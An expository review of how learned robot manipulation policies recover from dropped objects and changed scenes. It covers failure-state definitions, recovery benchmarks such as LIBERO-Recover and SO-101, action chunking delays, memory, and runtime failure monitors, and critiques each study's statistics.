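# Self-correcting robot policies: recovery from dropped objects and changed scenes, and how to verify that it is safe

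## What counts as a failure, a recovery and a safe recovery

Robots that handle objects sometimes drop them, miss grasps or find that an object has moved. Self-correction is a robot's ability to detect such a problem, choose a new course of action and carry it out without human help. Factory robots have mostly not needed this ability because they repeat the same motions in surroundings that engineers have arranged for them. Developers now want robots to work in homes, offices and shops. In the Stanford dissertation *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Agia (2026) argues that robots in such places will eventually meet situations that lead them into error, however much data they learn from.

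A policy is a rule that maps what the robot observes to what it does next. In a learned policy, the rule is a neural network whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) come from data rather than from a programmer. The best results so far come from imitation learning, in which people steer the robot through a task many times and the network learns to do what they did. The survey *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the simplest version, behaviour cloning, in which training minimises the average gap between the network's action and the expert's action in each recorded situation. This objective does not measure whether the task succeeds, and if none of the experts ever dropped anything, the network has no example of what to do after a drop.

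Many of these policies are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. A VLA takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and outputs robot actions. It starts as a vision-language model, a network that already handles images and text together, and is then trained further on robot data. The idea goes back to RT-2, though Song and colleagues note that some people now use the term for any model that goes directly from images and language to actions.

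These policies usually output an action chunk, which is a short sequence of actions. In Agia's notation, the policy predicts the next *h* actions, and the robot executes the first *k* of them before the policy gets new observations. In *LIBERO-Recover* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a simulated benchmark of recovery from failure, each policy outputs eight actions at a time and the robot executes them at twenty per second, so new images affect the motion only every 0.4 seconds. A bowl that slips from 20 centimetres above a table lands in about half that time, so it can land before the policy has a chance to respond.

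Suppose a robot arm is told to put a bowl on a plate. On the way, the bowl slips out of the gripper, lands on the table and rolls toward a glass and the table's edge. The arm might chase the bowl, wait for it to stop, or go round the glass to reach it. It might also carry on to the plate with nothing in its gripper. Liu and colleagues show a policy that misses a black bowl and then moves the empty gripper along the whole path to the plate, as if the grasp had worked.

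Early robot software had an explicit check against this. *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) describes PLANEX, the program that supervised how Shakey, a mobile robot developed by SRI in California from 1966 to 1972, carried out its plans. After each action, PLANEX searched for the latest point in the plan whose preconditions still held, so that it could skip a step that had become unnecessary, repeat one that had failed, or call for a new plan when no part of the old one applied. A policy trained only by imitation has no such list of what should be true after each step, and much recent work on recovery tries to supply a substitute.

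### Failure states

Before anyone can count recoveries they have to say what the robot is recovering from. Liu and colleagues give the most explicit definition. Write *l* for the instruction and *s* for the state of the robot and scene, and let G(*s*, *l*) = 1 when the scene satisfies the goal. A state *s*<sub>f</sub> is a failure state when four things hold:

- the robot's own preceding action brought it about;
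- the goal is unmet, so G(*s*<sub>f</sub>, *l*) = 0;
- continuing the current execution will not be enough to meet the goal;
- some other course of action, starting from *s*<sub>f</sub>, still would.

The third condition separates a failure from ordinary variation. If the bowl shifts a centimetre in the gripper but will still land on the plate, the scene has changed but nothing has failed. In the formula, the condition is that the policy, run from *s*<sub>f</sub>, does not reach the goal. Read literally, this would mean that no policy could recover on its own, because a state from which it recovered would not have been a failure state. The surrounding text gives a workable version, in which the original sequence of actions no longer reaches the goal. A policy that takes in new images and changes its actions can then count as having recovered.

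The fourth condition excludes the worst mishaps from recovery rates. A bowl that rolls off the table and smashes is a failure in the everyday sense, but it is not a failure state as defined here, because nothing the arm does will put that bowl on the plate. A bowl lying on the floor is not a failure state either if the arm is bolted to the table and can't reach it, though it might be for a robot on wheels. A recovery rate of 40% on failure states would therefore mean 40% of the mishaps that could still have been put right.

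The first condition is the most restrictive. Liu and colleagues built their test set from failures that six policies produced in simulation, and they injected no disturbance while the robots were acting. This keeps the failures realistic but excludes cases such as a person moving a bowl. A kitchen robot also has to handle those cases, and they are harder in one respect. The arm has done nothing wrong, so software that looks only for faults in its motion may find none. It makes sense to drop the first condition and to include unrecoverable states, since a robot should detect those too. A failure state in this wider sense is any state, reached during execution, from which continuing the current course will not complete the task.

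### Four levels of recovery

Liu and colleagues sort failure states into four levels by what the robot must fix before it can resume the original task.

| Level | What the recovery requires | The bowl |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Action retry | Repeat the action; the scene is essentially unchanged | The gripper closes on air and the bowl stands where it stood |
| 2. Action adaptation | Change the action to suit a moved but still usable object | The bowl has slid a few centimetres and needs a different approach |
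| 3. Object state recovery | Restore the object first, then resume the task | The bowl lies upside down and the arm must turn it over |
| 4. Environmental recovery | Clear or restore something the task never mentioned | The bowl is fine, but it has knocked the glass onto the plate |

The boundary between levels two and three is a matter of judgement. Liu and colleagues place a moka pot that has fallen on its side at level two, presumably because the gripper can still grasp it from another angle, but they illustrate level three with a bowl that a failed grasp has displaced. They used a vision-language model to label each failure initially from video, and four people with experience of steering robots by hand reviewed the labels. I would not read much into whether a borderline case is labelled two or three. The broader distinction between adjusting the next movement and first restoring the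 scene does seem to matter, and the success rates they report are generally much lower when the scene needs restoring.

The levels also don't account for time. While the bowl is rolling, a small change of aim might be enough to catch it. A second later, it may have pushed the glass into the robot's path or fallen over the edge, where none of the levels applies. If a robot takes three seconds to work out the right response to the scene it photographed, the scene can change in that time and make the response wrong.

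### Completing the task and staying safe

A recovery is the sequence of actions that takes the robot from a failure state back to progress on the original task. Researchers often use a stricter test, requiring the robot to complete the task, because completion is easier to score than progress. Liu and colleagues start each trial from a recorded failure and count it as a success if the robot completes the original task within 520 control steps, or 26 seconds. The recovery rate is the share of trials that succeed.

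This measure depends on the task goal alone. If the arm sweeps the glass off the table on its way to the bowl, then sets the bowl neatly on the plate, the trial counts as a full success. An arm that stops, backs away from the glass and never picks up the bowl has failed the task but, provided the bowl has come to rest, has probably harmed nothing. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), another simulated benchmark, counts safe successes, unsafe successes, safe failures and unsafe failures separately. Separating the failures is as useful as separating the successes, because Lyu and colleagues found that the weaker policies in their tests tended to fail more dangerously.

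In simulation, robot policies often complete a task but break a safety limit while doing it. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) added safety checks to two existing simulated benchmarks without changing the tasks. Fifteen policies completed more than 90% of their tabletop tasks, but each broke at least one safety limit in 18% to 28% of its runs. In the kitchen tasks, policies broke at least one limit in 38% to 56% of their *successful* runs.

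The limits behind those numbers are tight. A violation is moving a bystander object, such as a glass, by more than 5 millimetres, exerting a contact force above 200 newtons, or tilting a carried object by more than 15 degrees when the task does not call for it. Fan and colleagues describe these thresholds as stand-ins for use in simulation, not as certified limits for real hardware. The figures are good evidence that successful runs include a lot of rough handling, but much weaker evidence of how often anything would break.

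Such scores are also hard to apply to recovery. One of the checks flags a held object that slips more than 2 centimetres while the gripper is still touching it. Where that check applies, a run in which the bowl slips out can count as unsafe before the recovery begins, however careful the robot is afterwards. A safe recovery is therefore one that breaks no stated safety limit from the failure state onwards, whether or not the robot completes the task. For example, an arm that regains hold of the bowl without touching the glass, and then runs out of time, has recovered safely.

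Someone has to state the limits beforehand, for example as formal specifications. A recovery can satisfy all of them and still do damage that nobody listed. The checks in *SafeVLA-Bench*, for instance, don't cover how close the arm comes to a person or whether liquid actually spills.

### Three ways to adapt during a run

A robot can change course by quite different means, and the means affects how much anyone can show about its safety in advance.

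In the mildest form of self-correction, a policy with fixed weights reacts to new images. If the bowl has moved 10 centimetres to the left, the camera shows it there and the next action chunk moves the arm left. This is the easiest case to verify, in the sense of showing by test or proof that behaviour stays within its limits, because the network that acts is the one engineers tested. Verification is still not easy, because each action alters the next image, so small errors can build up and lead to scenes that no tester tried. Many current policies also sample their actions at random, so the same scene can produce different motions.

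Alternatively, the robot can compose a new plan during the run. Software around the policy might decide to move the glass aside, pick up the bowl, and then return to the original instruction. Every component may be fixed, and engineers may have tested each one separately, but they have probably not tested this sequence. A robot with 20 skills can form 3.2 million different five-step plans, even without counting the choice of object for each step. Agia points out that behaviours which are reliable alone often fail in combination, because an early step can spoil the conditions for a later one. For example, the arm may set the glass down where its elbow has to pass when it reaches for the bowl. This adds uncertainty about which skills will run, and in what order, to the uncertainty about how each skill responds to images.

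The robot can also change its policy's weights while in use. In online reinforcement learning, for example, the policy keeps collecting experience, and training adjusts it toward actions that earned more reward. After an update, the old test results apply to a policy the robot no longer runs. The same weights govern catching bowls and carrying glasses, so an update that improves catching can make carrying worse, with no visible sign until the robot next carries a glass. A tester can list the skills in a fixed set, but when the skills change with the weights, the tester must either repeat the tests after each update or show that some property holds for every policy the updates could produce.

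This ordering is by how hard the evidence is to get, not by danger. A policy that has learned from its last hundred drops may well be safer than the version originally shipped, but it is harder to verify that it is.

### Why repair matters in long tasks

Recovery matters even when policies complete most short tasks, mostly because the chance of failure grows with the number of steps. Suppose a task has ten independent steps that each succeed 95% of the time. The whole task then succeeds with probability 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60%. If the robot repairs a share *r* of its step failures, that probability rises to (0.95 + 0.05*r*)<sup>10</sup>. Repairing 30% of them brings it to about 70%, and repairing 80% brings it to about 90%. Without any repair, each step's failure rate would have to fall from 5% to 1% to reach 90%.

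Assuming that steps fail independently is convenient but surely wrong, and the error can go either way. If some runs are harder than others, for example because a bowl is greasy throughout, failures concentrate in those runs and more tasks succeed than the formula predicts. If a failed repair leaves the scene worse than before, later steps become harder and the formula overestimates success. Liu and colleagues illustrate the second effect with one run in which a policy had to stack two bowls. The policy could still finish when restarted from points before the failure, but never did when restarted from points during or after it.

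The formula also doesn't measure safety. With 80% of step failures repaired, the robot must still attempt about 48 repairs per hundred runs of the ten-step task. If one attempt in ten breaks a safety limit, those hundred runs would include roughly five violations, which would not appear in the 90% completion rate.

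## Recovery by the policy alone: how it works and how often it succeeds

The simplest form of recovery needs no added software, because the policy reacts to each new set of camera images. If a bowl slips out of the gripper and ends up standing a few centimetres from where it started, the new images look much like the start of the task, which the policy has learned to handle from many demonstrations. It can open the gripper, move to the bowl and try again, even if nobody demonstrated how to respond to a drop.

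A policy can recover on its own only as far as the new scene resembles something useful in its training data. The data may contain nothing like an upside-down bowl. An empty gripper halfway to the plate is worse, because every successful demonstration includes an arm in that position with its gripper closed, and the images differ only in the missing bowl. If the policy's output depends more on the arm's posture than on the bowl, the arm continues to the plate without the bowl.

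### The delay before a correction

A robot that executes 20 actions per second takes 1.6 seconds to finish a chunk of 32. If the bowl slips and rolls away at 0.2 metres per second just after the policy has received its images, it travels 32 centimetres before new images can affect the robot's motion. With a chunk of 4 actions, the wait is 0.2 seconds and the bowl travels 4 centimetres.

Computing time adds to this. Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, define the inference delay *d* as the number of control steps from when an observation arrives to when the policy has a chunk ready. They used π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence that controls a robot at 50 actions per second. With their method, the model needed 97 milliseconds and the network connection added another 10 to 20, so *d* was about 6. Larger or less optimised models take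 longer. Black and colleagues cite 321 milliseconds for a speed-optimised version of OpenVLA, an open-source VLA.

If the system starts computing a new chunk every *s* steps, an event just after one observation cannot affect the motion until *s* + *d* steps later. With *s* = 25 and *d* = 6, the delay is 31 steps, or 0.62 seconds, and the bowl has rolled 12 centimetres by then. An extra 200 milliseconds of computing or network time increases the delay to 0.82 seconds and the distance to 16 centimetres.

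Shorter chunks seem to help recovery. Liu and colleagues varied the number of actions that the robot executes before the policy sees new images, from 4 to 32, and found that the recovery rate fell as the number rose in all four of their task groups. The largest drops generally came at the longest chunks. According to the paper, the policies predict eight actions at a time and the prediction length stayed the same, but a robot can't execute 32 actions from a prediction of eight. Perhaps the researchers retrained the policies to output longer chunks, in which case the comparison mixes the effects of slower feedback and different training. The simulator also pauses while a policy computes, so the test leaves out the delay *d*.

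### Real-time chunking

Very short chunks cause problems when a scene allows more than one good movement, as many do. The arm can pass the glass on the left or on the right, and because the policy samples its actions at random, one chunk may start to the left and the next may turn right. The switch produces a kind of jerk that the training data never contained. Averaging the two chunks would steer the arm into the glass. Many systems avoid the problem by executing a long chunk, pausing while the policy computes, and then starting the next, but the pauses slow the robot down and make its motion unlike the demonstrations.

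Black and colleagues' method, real-time chunking, computes the next chunk while the robot is still executing the current one, and it makes the new chunk continue the old. It applies to policies that start from random noise and refine it into a chunk of actions over several steps, as many VLAs now do. At each refinement step the method pulls the emerging chunk toward the actions left over from the old one. Let *H* be the number of actions in a chunk and count the new chunk's actions from *i* = 0. The strength of the pull on action *i* is

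- 1 if *i* < *d*, because the robot will have executed these actions before the new chunk is ready;
- *c*<sub>i</sub>(e<sup>*c*<sub>i</sub></sup> − 1)/(e − 1) if *d* ≤ *i* < *H* − *s*, where *c*<sub>i</sub> = (*H* − *s* − *i*)/(*H* − *s* − *d* + 1);
- 0 if *i* ≥ *H* − *s*, where the old chunk has no actions left to match.

With *H* = 50, *s* = 25 and *d* = 6, the first six actions are frozen. The pull falls from 0.88 on the seventh action to 0.19 on the sixteenth, and the last 25 actions are free. A pull on the frozen actions alone is often too weak to stop the new chunk from switching to the other side of the glass, so the pull declines gradually over the actions that follow.

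This is a compromise when the robot drops a bowl, because the leftover actions were planned while the bowl was still in the gripper. For about 0.4 seconds after the frozen part, they still pull the arm toward the plate, though more and more weakly. Black and colleagues measured task success and speed, not the response to a sudden drop, so it is hard to say how much this slows a necessary change of course. In a simulated benchmark of 12 fast tasks that included throwing, catching and balancing, with random noise added to the actions, real-time chunking always did better as the interval between new chunks shortened. This at least suggests that the pull does not cancel the benefit of newer images.

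The physical tests consisted of 480 runs across six two-armed tasks, including folding shirts, plugging in a network cable and lighting a candle with a match. Adding 100 or 200 milliseconds of delay did not reduce the robot's average rate of progress under real-time chunking, but steadily reduced it under pause-and-compute. Under both methods that averaged overlapping chunks, the delay made the arms oscillate strongly enough to trigger the robot's protective stop.

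In every task except lighting the candle, the robot could retry until time ran out, and Black and colleagues remark that π0.5 generally retries robustly. In those tasks, pause-and-compute often reached a final score similar to that of real-time chunking, but it took longer and made more mistakes and retries. Real-time chunking had a large advantage in final score in the candle task, where a spoiled attempt could not be repeated, and also in bed making, where retrying was possible but the policy struggled with the pillows. Retrying can therefore make up for a good deal of clumsiness when a mistake only loses time, but not when the mistake can't be undone, as with a burnt-out match or a broken glass.

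Real-time chunking takes 97 milliseconds of computing time, compared with 76 for the plain policy. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) moves this work into training, so nothing extra has to run on the robot, and reports better results than the earlier strategies.

### Memory of earlier attempts

Faster feedback does not help a policy that makes the same mistake every time. Many VLAs act only on the current images. If the gripper closes just above the rim of the bowl and comes up empty, the scene is almost the same as before, so the policy is likely to output almost the same movement. Random sampling adds some variety, but the input contains no record that the last grasp was too high.

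In March 2026, Physical Intelligence announced MEM, a system with such a record (Torne, Pertsch and colleagues, *MEM*, 2026). It adds two kinds of memory to π0.6, a successor of π0.5. For recent events, the policy receives past camera images as well as the current ones. Training began with six observations one second apart, and the memory later grew to as many as 18 images covering 54 seconds. To limit the computation, every fourth layer of the image encoder compares each patch of the picture with the same patch at earlier moments. The encoder then passes on only its result for the present moment, so the rest of the model has no more data to process than with a single image. A robot with this memory can, for example, change its grasp after failing to pick something up.

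Fifteen minutes of images would take up too much room, so for longer periods MEM keeps a short written summary. A high-level part of the policy reads the previous summary and the current images, chooses the next subtask, and rewrites the summary. After the robot has put a plate in a cupboard and picked up a bowl, the summary records both. Torne and colleagues produced training examples by giving a language model the list of subtasks in a recorded run, each marked as a success or a failure, and having it write down whatever mattered for the rest of the task. The summary can record that a subtask has failed several times, but not the angle and height of a failed grasp, so the system needs the image memory as well.

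Memory can also make a policy worse. Physical Intelligence mentions "causal confusion", in which a policy with access to its past learns misleading correlations. In demonstrations, an arm moving toward the plate nearly always keeps going, so the network may learn to continue its recent motion instead of checking whether the bowl is still there. Torne and colleagues needed no special remedy for this, and they suggest that their large and varied training data may be why. Those data included human corrections and runs by earlier policies, so memory may not be the only reason such a system recovers better.

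Liu and colleagues tried to measure the effect of memory on recovery by giving policies earlier images. They report that the average recovery rate rose from 17.8% to 18.9% for GR00T N1.5, a policy based on a model from Nvidia, and from 20.8% to 26.8% for OpenVLA-OFT, a variant of OpenVLA. According to the main text, the policies received the first image of the task, which would let them compare the disturbed scene with the original one. According to the appendix, however, they received the eight images before the current one.

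A more serious problem with the comparison is that, according to the appendix, the versions with temporal context had the same additional training on recorded human recoveries as another set of policies. If so, the fair comparison is with those policies, which averaged 21.2% for GR00T and 25.4% for OpenVLA-OFT. The versions with extra images averaged 2.3 points lower for GR00T and 1.4 points higher for OpenVLA-OFT, which isn't much evidence that memory helps or hurts.

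A policy with memory is harder to verify because its response depends on a sequence of images, not just the present scene. *SimpleMemVLA* (2026) describes a policy that takes its sampled camera history as a video, with no separate memory module. Editing the recorded history changed what the policy did, without any change to its weights. On a physical two-armed robot, the policy used its history to finish two tasks in which the decisive evidence had disappeared before the robot acted, as it might if a bowl rolled behind a box. Two identical scenes can therefore lead to different actions, and the number of cases to test grows with the length of the history.

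### Position information that the arm does not follow

A policy can also miss an object that its cameras show clearly. In *ProbeAct*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) examined whether the policy loses the object's position between the image and the movement. They used OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-plus, a simulated benchmark that changes the lighting, camera angle, object layout and other features of familiar tasks. They trained a probe, a small separate network, to estimate object positions from the policy's internal activity, using 50,000 examples with true positions from the simulator.

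Over 300 runs with rearranged objects, Zhang and colleagues compared the probe's estimate of the object's position with where the gripper first closed. In successful runs, the probe was off by 3.4 centimetres on average and the gripper by 7.8. In failed runs, the gripper closed 34.9 centimetres from the object, while the probe's error was 10.4 centimetres according to the paper's table and 12.4 according to its text. They conclude that the policy still represents the scene accurately and that the failures come from how it turns that representation into movement.

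These results support a weaker conclusion. The probe's error was about three times as large in failed runs as in successful ones, so something had already gone wrong before the movement stage. An error of 10 centimetres is also enough to miss most bowls. The comparison favours the probe as well, because the failed runs include those in which the gripper closed in the wrong place, and selecting them raises the gripper's average error. Finally, the probe is a four-layer network trained separately on true positions, so its success shows that the policy's internal activity contains position information, but not that the rest of the policy could use it in that form. Even so, the difference between the probe's 10 centimetres and the gripper's 35 is large, and it suggests that better cameras alone would not fix these failures. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) studies a similar gap in π0.5 and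 a newer GR00T model. It changes the object named in the instruction while keeping the scene the same, then probes whether the policy's internal activity still identifies the right object.

Zhang and colleagues also built a recovery system around the probe. This goes beyond recovery by the policy alone, but it gives some idea of how useful the unused information is. The system registers a failed grasp when the gripper closes completely, or when the hand rises but the object's estimated position does not. It registers a drop when the fingers snap shut while the arm is carrying something. After one failure, it pushes the hand back and lets the policy try again. If the robot fails again in the same area, the system marks a sphere around that spot and deflects the hand from it until the hand gets close to the target. The spheres mark where grasps have failed rather than where contact would do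 harm, so they don't protect a glass beside the bowl.

This system raised the success rate on LIBERO-plus from 69.6% to 74.1%. The largest gains came when the robot started from an unusual pose (31.9% to 40.3%) or the camera had moved (56.4% to 63.8%). Zhang and colleagues break down the results for 2,591 tasks in one of the four task groups. The policy alone ran out of time on 875 of them, and with the system added it completed 151 of those, or 17%. The breakdown does not account for 73 tasks, which by elimination should be ones that the policy completed alone but failed with the system added. These tests were all run in simulation with idealised rigid objects, and Zhang and colleagues have yet to test the system with the variable friction, soft objects and noisy joint sensors of a real robot.

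### Recovery rates in simulation

Liu and colleagues' benchmark, LIBERO-Recover, has the more detailed figures on unaided recovery. It contains 2,178 failure states from policies' attempts at 130 simulated tasks. Six policies started from each state ten times. Before every attempt, the simulator shifted each movable object by up to 2 centimetres in each horizontal direction. Half of the attempts began with the gripper open and half with it fully closed.

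The table below gives the lowest and highest recovery rate among the six policies, for each of the four levels of recovery described earlier.

| Task group | Action retry | Action adaptation | Object state recovery | Environmental recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial (one bowl, ten starting places) | 7–41% | 4–13% | 7–14% | 0–12% |
| Object (ten objects into a basket) | 9–56% | 25–42% | 9–35% | 0–12% |
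| Goal (one scene, ten goals) | 31–57% | 19–42% | 4–9% | 0–4% |
| LIBERO-100 (100 varied tasks) | 11–39% | 8–21% | 10–18% | 0% |

The success rate, as a simple average over policies and task groups, is 33% when the robot only has to repeat an action, 22% when it has to adapt the action, 14% when it must first restore the object, and 3% when it must first clear something else out of the way. Not every policy follows this pattern, although Liu and colleagues describe the decline as consistent across levels. For instance, GR00T did slightly better on LIBERO-100 at restoring objects (17.6%) than at simple retries (14.3%). The drop at the last level is much clearer, with all six policies scoring zero on LIBERO-100.

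Their videos show these failures. In one task, the robot should pick up a wine bottle, but a bowl blocks the way. The policy repeats its ordinary grasping motion without ever moving the bowl aside, hits the bowl, and makes the scene even harder to recover from. In another, a moka pot has fallen on its side, and the gripper keeps approaching as if the pot were upright. Neither policy corrected its approach, although both had been trained on human recoveries.

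Success on the standard tasks was a poor guide to recovery. OpenVLA-OFT completes 97.1% of the standard tasks, but its average recovery rate is 20.8% according to the paper's text. The four values in its table average 23.0%, which is probably the right figure, since the other averages in that discussion match their tables. On LIBERO-100, Wan2-Policy, a policy built on a video-generation model, beats GR00T by 14.4 points on standard tasks but trails it by 5 points after a failure.

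### How far to trust the benchmark

The benchmark takes its states from runs that went wrong, so it leaves out many of the slips that policies already correct, such as a missed grasp followed by a successful second try. OpenVLA-OFT's recovery rate of 23% therefore does not mean that it fails to correct three slips out of four in ordinary use.

The failed runs were probably hard even before anything went wrong. Liu and colleagues measured how often the policies finish the task from points before and after the failure. Averaged over policies, success fell from 15.0% to 6.7% in the Spatial group, from 38.3% to 5.0% in Object, from 35.5% to 4.0% in Goal, and from 26.2% to 0.3% on LIBERO-100. These steep falls support the claim that a failure makes the rest of the task much harder. But policies that complete most standard tasks finished only 15% to 38% of these runs even from before the failure,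 so some of the low recovery rate must come from difficult scenes rather than from the failure itself.

Half of all attempts also start with the gripper closed, which adds to the difficulty. Liu and colleagues chose this condition because policies rarely encounter it at the start of a standard task. It is realistic after a missed grasp but less so in other states.

The policies' names can also be misleading. Liu and colleagues rebuilt all six in a common software framework, mostly on versions of Qwen, a family of vision-language models, and trained them on LIBERO demonstrations. This makes the comparison of designs more even, but the "π0" result is for a rebuilt model, not the one that Physical Intelligence trained on a large collection of robot data and released. Newer models may do better, but the study used π0.5 only to produce some of the failures.

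Some of the numbers look wrong. The entries for π0 and OpenVLA-OFT match to the first decimal place in seven of 16 cells, including all four on LIBERO-100. One match is a shared zero, which is unremarkable, but six others between different policies, over so many attempts, are hard to attribute to chance. A copying error seems more likely. Until someone explains the matches, the table can't support a ranking of those two policies.

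Liu and colleagues also report a consistency score, defined as one minus the standard deviation of a policy's recovery rates across tasks. The two policies built on video-generation models scored highest, at 0.884 and 0.870, and the suggested reason is that these models learn how actions change a scene. Another explanation is that their recovery rates are among the lowest in the table, which left less room for variation. A policy that fails every time gets a perfect score of 1, and one whose rates all lie between 0 and 20% can't score below 0.9. The appendix warns that the score needs to be read together with the recovery rate, so these high scores are only weak evidence in the two policies' favour.

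The finding about recovery training needs a similar check. When the policies also trained on human recoveries, GR00T's average recovery rate rose from 17.8% to 21.2%, and OpenVLA-OFT's from 23.0% to 25.4%. Success on the standard tasks barely changed, from 86.5% to 87.2% for GR00T and from 97.1% to 96.6% for OpenVLA-OFT. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a "failure-recovery transfer gap", meaning that what the policies learned from prepared failure states did not help with failures they caused themselves.

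But even complete transfer would have produced hardly any gain. Suppose that every failed standard run passes through one failure state and that the policy recovers from such states at its benchmark rate. GR00T failed 13.5% of its standard runs and recovered from 17.8% of failures on the benchmark, which implies that about 16.4% of standard runs reached a failure state. Recovering from 21.2% of them instead would raise overall success to about 87.1%, and the measured value was 87.2%. For OpenVLA-OFT, the expected gain is less than 0.1 percentage points because it fails so few standard runs. The model is crude, but it shows that the experiment could not have detected a gain this small. The disappointing result is that the training improved recovery so little.

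### Recovery on a real arm

Simulation leaves out worn gears, loose joints and slightly misaligned cameras. Yu and Qiu (2026), in *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, tested four policies on a cheap open-source arm that has all of these problems. π0.5, Wall-X and SmolVLA are VLAs, while ACT learns by imitation and has no vision-language model. The four tasks were moving a pen, sorting blocks by colour, packing snacks into a box, and putting a pen into a holder. Each policy trained on 100 demonstrations per task and then attempted each task 20 times, for 320 runs in total.

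Yu and Qiu count a recovery when the policy restores a valid state after a failure and continues the task without human help. The recovery rate is the number of recoveries divided by the number of chances to recover. The intervals below are 95% Wilson intervals calculated from their counts. Wilson intervals are a standard way to express the uncertainty in a proportion from a small sample.

| Policy | Task success | Recoveries | Recovery rate | 95% interval |
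|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 56% | 8 of 26 | 31% | 17–50% |
| Wall-X | 51% | 8 of 39 | 21% | 11–36% |
| ACT | 34% | 2 of 31 | 6% | 2–21% |
| SmolVLA | 33% | 1 of 31 | 3% | 1–16% |

With so few chances, it is unclear whether π0.5 recovers more or less often than Wall-X. Recovery rates also varied widely between tasks. π0.5 recovered in 6 of 12 chances while packing snacks and in none of 8 while sorting by colour, so a different mix of tasks would have given a different overall rate.

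The number of chances to recover is also uncertain. By Yu and Qiu's definition, it should include every failure event. π0.5 failed 35 of its 80 runs, and each failed run must contain at least one failure from which it did not recover. Yu and Qiu label the eight recoveries as successes, so these presumably happened in other runs, and the total should then be at least 43 rather than 26. They must have left some failures out, perhaps because they judged those failures impossible to repair, but they state no such rule. If every failed run counts as one missed chance, π0.5 recovered in 8 of 43 cases (19%) and Wall-X in 8 of 47 (17%), which removes most of the difference between them.

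These rates aren't comparable with the simulated ones. Liu and colleagues restart a policy from a recorded failure and require it to finish the task, whereas Yu and Qiu watch for failures as they occur and require only a return to progress. Neither study counts what the arm knocked over on the way. Newer models have also appeared since π0.5 came out in 2025. Torne and colleagues have worked with π0.6, and *Short and Long-Term Memory as an Essential Ingredient for Long-Horizon Manipulation* (Torne, 2026) refers to π0.7. The 31% figure comes from one earlier model on one inexpensive arm after modest training.

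Yu and Qiu also classified the failed runs. More than 90% of every policy's failed runs contained a repetition loop, in which the arm repeated the same motions without making progress. The policies were therefore retrying, but the retries did not work. Yu and Qiu also recorded a "state mismatch" whenever the robot continued as if a failed step had worked, such as moving an empty gripper to the box after a missed grasp. This happened in 98% of ACT's failed runs, 70% of SmolVLA's, 62% of Wall-X's and 46% of π0.5's.

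## Detecting a failure while the robot is acting

A policy that carries on after a missed grasp, as all four of Yu and Qiu's policies sometimes did, needs other software to detect the failure. This software, called a runtime monitor, raises an alarm during a run when it finds signs that the robot is failing or about to fail. It can use gripper readings, the policy's proposed actions, the policy's internal activity or the camera images.

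Researchers usually score a monitor on whole runs. The detection rate is the share of failed runs in which it raised an alarm at any point, and the false-alarm rate is the share of successful runs in which it did. Many papers give only the balanced accuracy, which is the average of the detection rate and the share of successful runs without an alarm, so random guessing scores about 50%.

Under this scoring, an alarm in a failed run counts as correct even if it comes before anything has gone wrong, or too late to help. An alarm at the moment the arm drops the bowl counts as a false alarm if the policy then picks the bowl up again unaided.

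### Gripper position and motor load

The easiest signal to get comes from the gripper's motor. When the fingers close on the rim of a bowl, they stop at the thickness of the rim and the motor load rises. When they close on nothing, they keep going until they meet. If the bowl slips out on the way to the plate, the fingers suddenly close further.

A thesis from the University of Gothenburg, *Assessment and Failure Recovery in Remote Vision-Language-Action Deployment*, presents a monitor called Failure-Aware Recovery that uses this signal. The monitor reads the planned gripper state from the policy's queue of upcoming actions and compares it with the measured motor load and position. If the gripper should be holding something but the measurements indicate that it is empty, the monitor registers an empty grasp or a slip. It needs no extra sensors, policy retraining or additional learned model.

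In tests where scripted human interference forced empty grasps, task success rose from 32% to 100% for π0.5 and from 40% to 82% for SmolVLA. These figures measure detection and recovery motion together, so they don't provide a separate detection rate or false-alarm rate. However, the monitor is very unlikely to have missed many empty grasps with π0.5, because task success reached 100%.

Gripper measurements can show that the bowl has slipped, but not that it is rolling toward the glass, because they don't cover objects outside the gripper. They also can't show that the arm has picked up the wrong bowl, or has put the right one beside the plate instead of on it. Drops are probably harder to detect with very thin objects too, because the fingers end up almost closed whether or not they are holding something.

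### Disagreement between successive chunks

Agia's dissertation describes Sentinel, a monitor with two parts. The first, STAC, compares the actions the policy planned a moment ago with those it now plans for the same period. If the policy predicts a chunk of *h* actions and the robot executes *k* of them before the next prediction, successive chunks overlap for *h* − *k* actions. If the old chunk passes a glass on the left and the new one passes it on the right, the overlapping parts differ.

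Comparing one old chunk with one new chunk would be misleading, because a policy that samples at random can produce different but equally good movements. STAC therefore draws a batch of chunks at each prediction and estimates a statistical distance *D* between the two batches. The distance is small when both batches could have come from the same distribution. STAC then adds up the distances since the start of the run. After *j* predictions, at step *t* = *jk*, the score is

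η<sub>*t*</sub> = *D*(π̄<sub>0</sub>, π̃<sub>*k*</sub>) + *D*(π̄<sub>*k*</sub>, π̃<sub>2*k*</sub>) + … + *D*(π̄<sub>(*j*−1)*k*</sub>, π̃<sub>*jk*</sub>),

where π̄ is the distribution of the overlapping actions as the policy predicted them first, and π̃ is the distribution of the same actions as predicted *k* steps later. The monitor raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Agia set the threshold from successful runs alone, at the level that 95% of their final scores stayed below.

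In one simulated test, two mobile robots had to close a box. The threshold came from 50 successful runs. Changing the size of the box then reduced the policy's success rate from 91% to 41%. Across the ordinary and altered runs, STAC detected 99% of failures and raised a false alarm in 6% of successes. In a test with a real robot pushing a chair, where the threshold came from only 10 runs, STAC detected 8 of 10 failures and raised one false alarm in 10 successes. The alarms came 9.8 seconds into the run on average.

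Adding up scores from the start of a run can delay the alarm after a sudden event. If the bowl slips early, the total is still far below what a complete successful run reaches, and disagreement has to build up before the alarm sounds. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) compared running totals with sums over a short recent period and concluded that the running totals identified failed runs mainly because those runs lasted longer.

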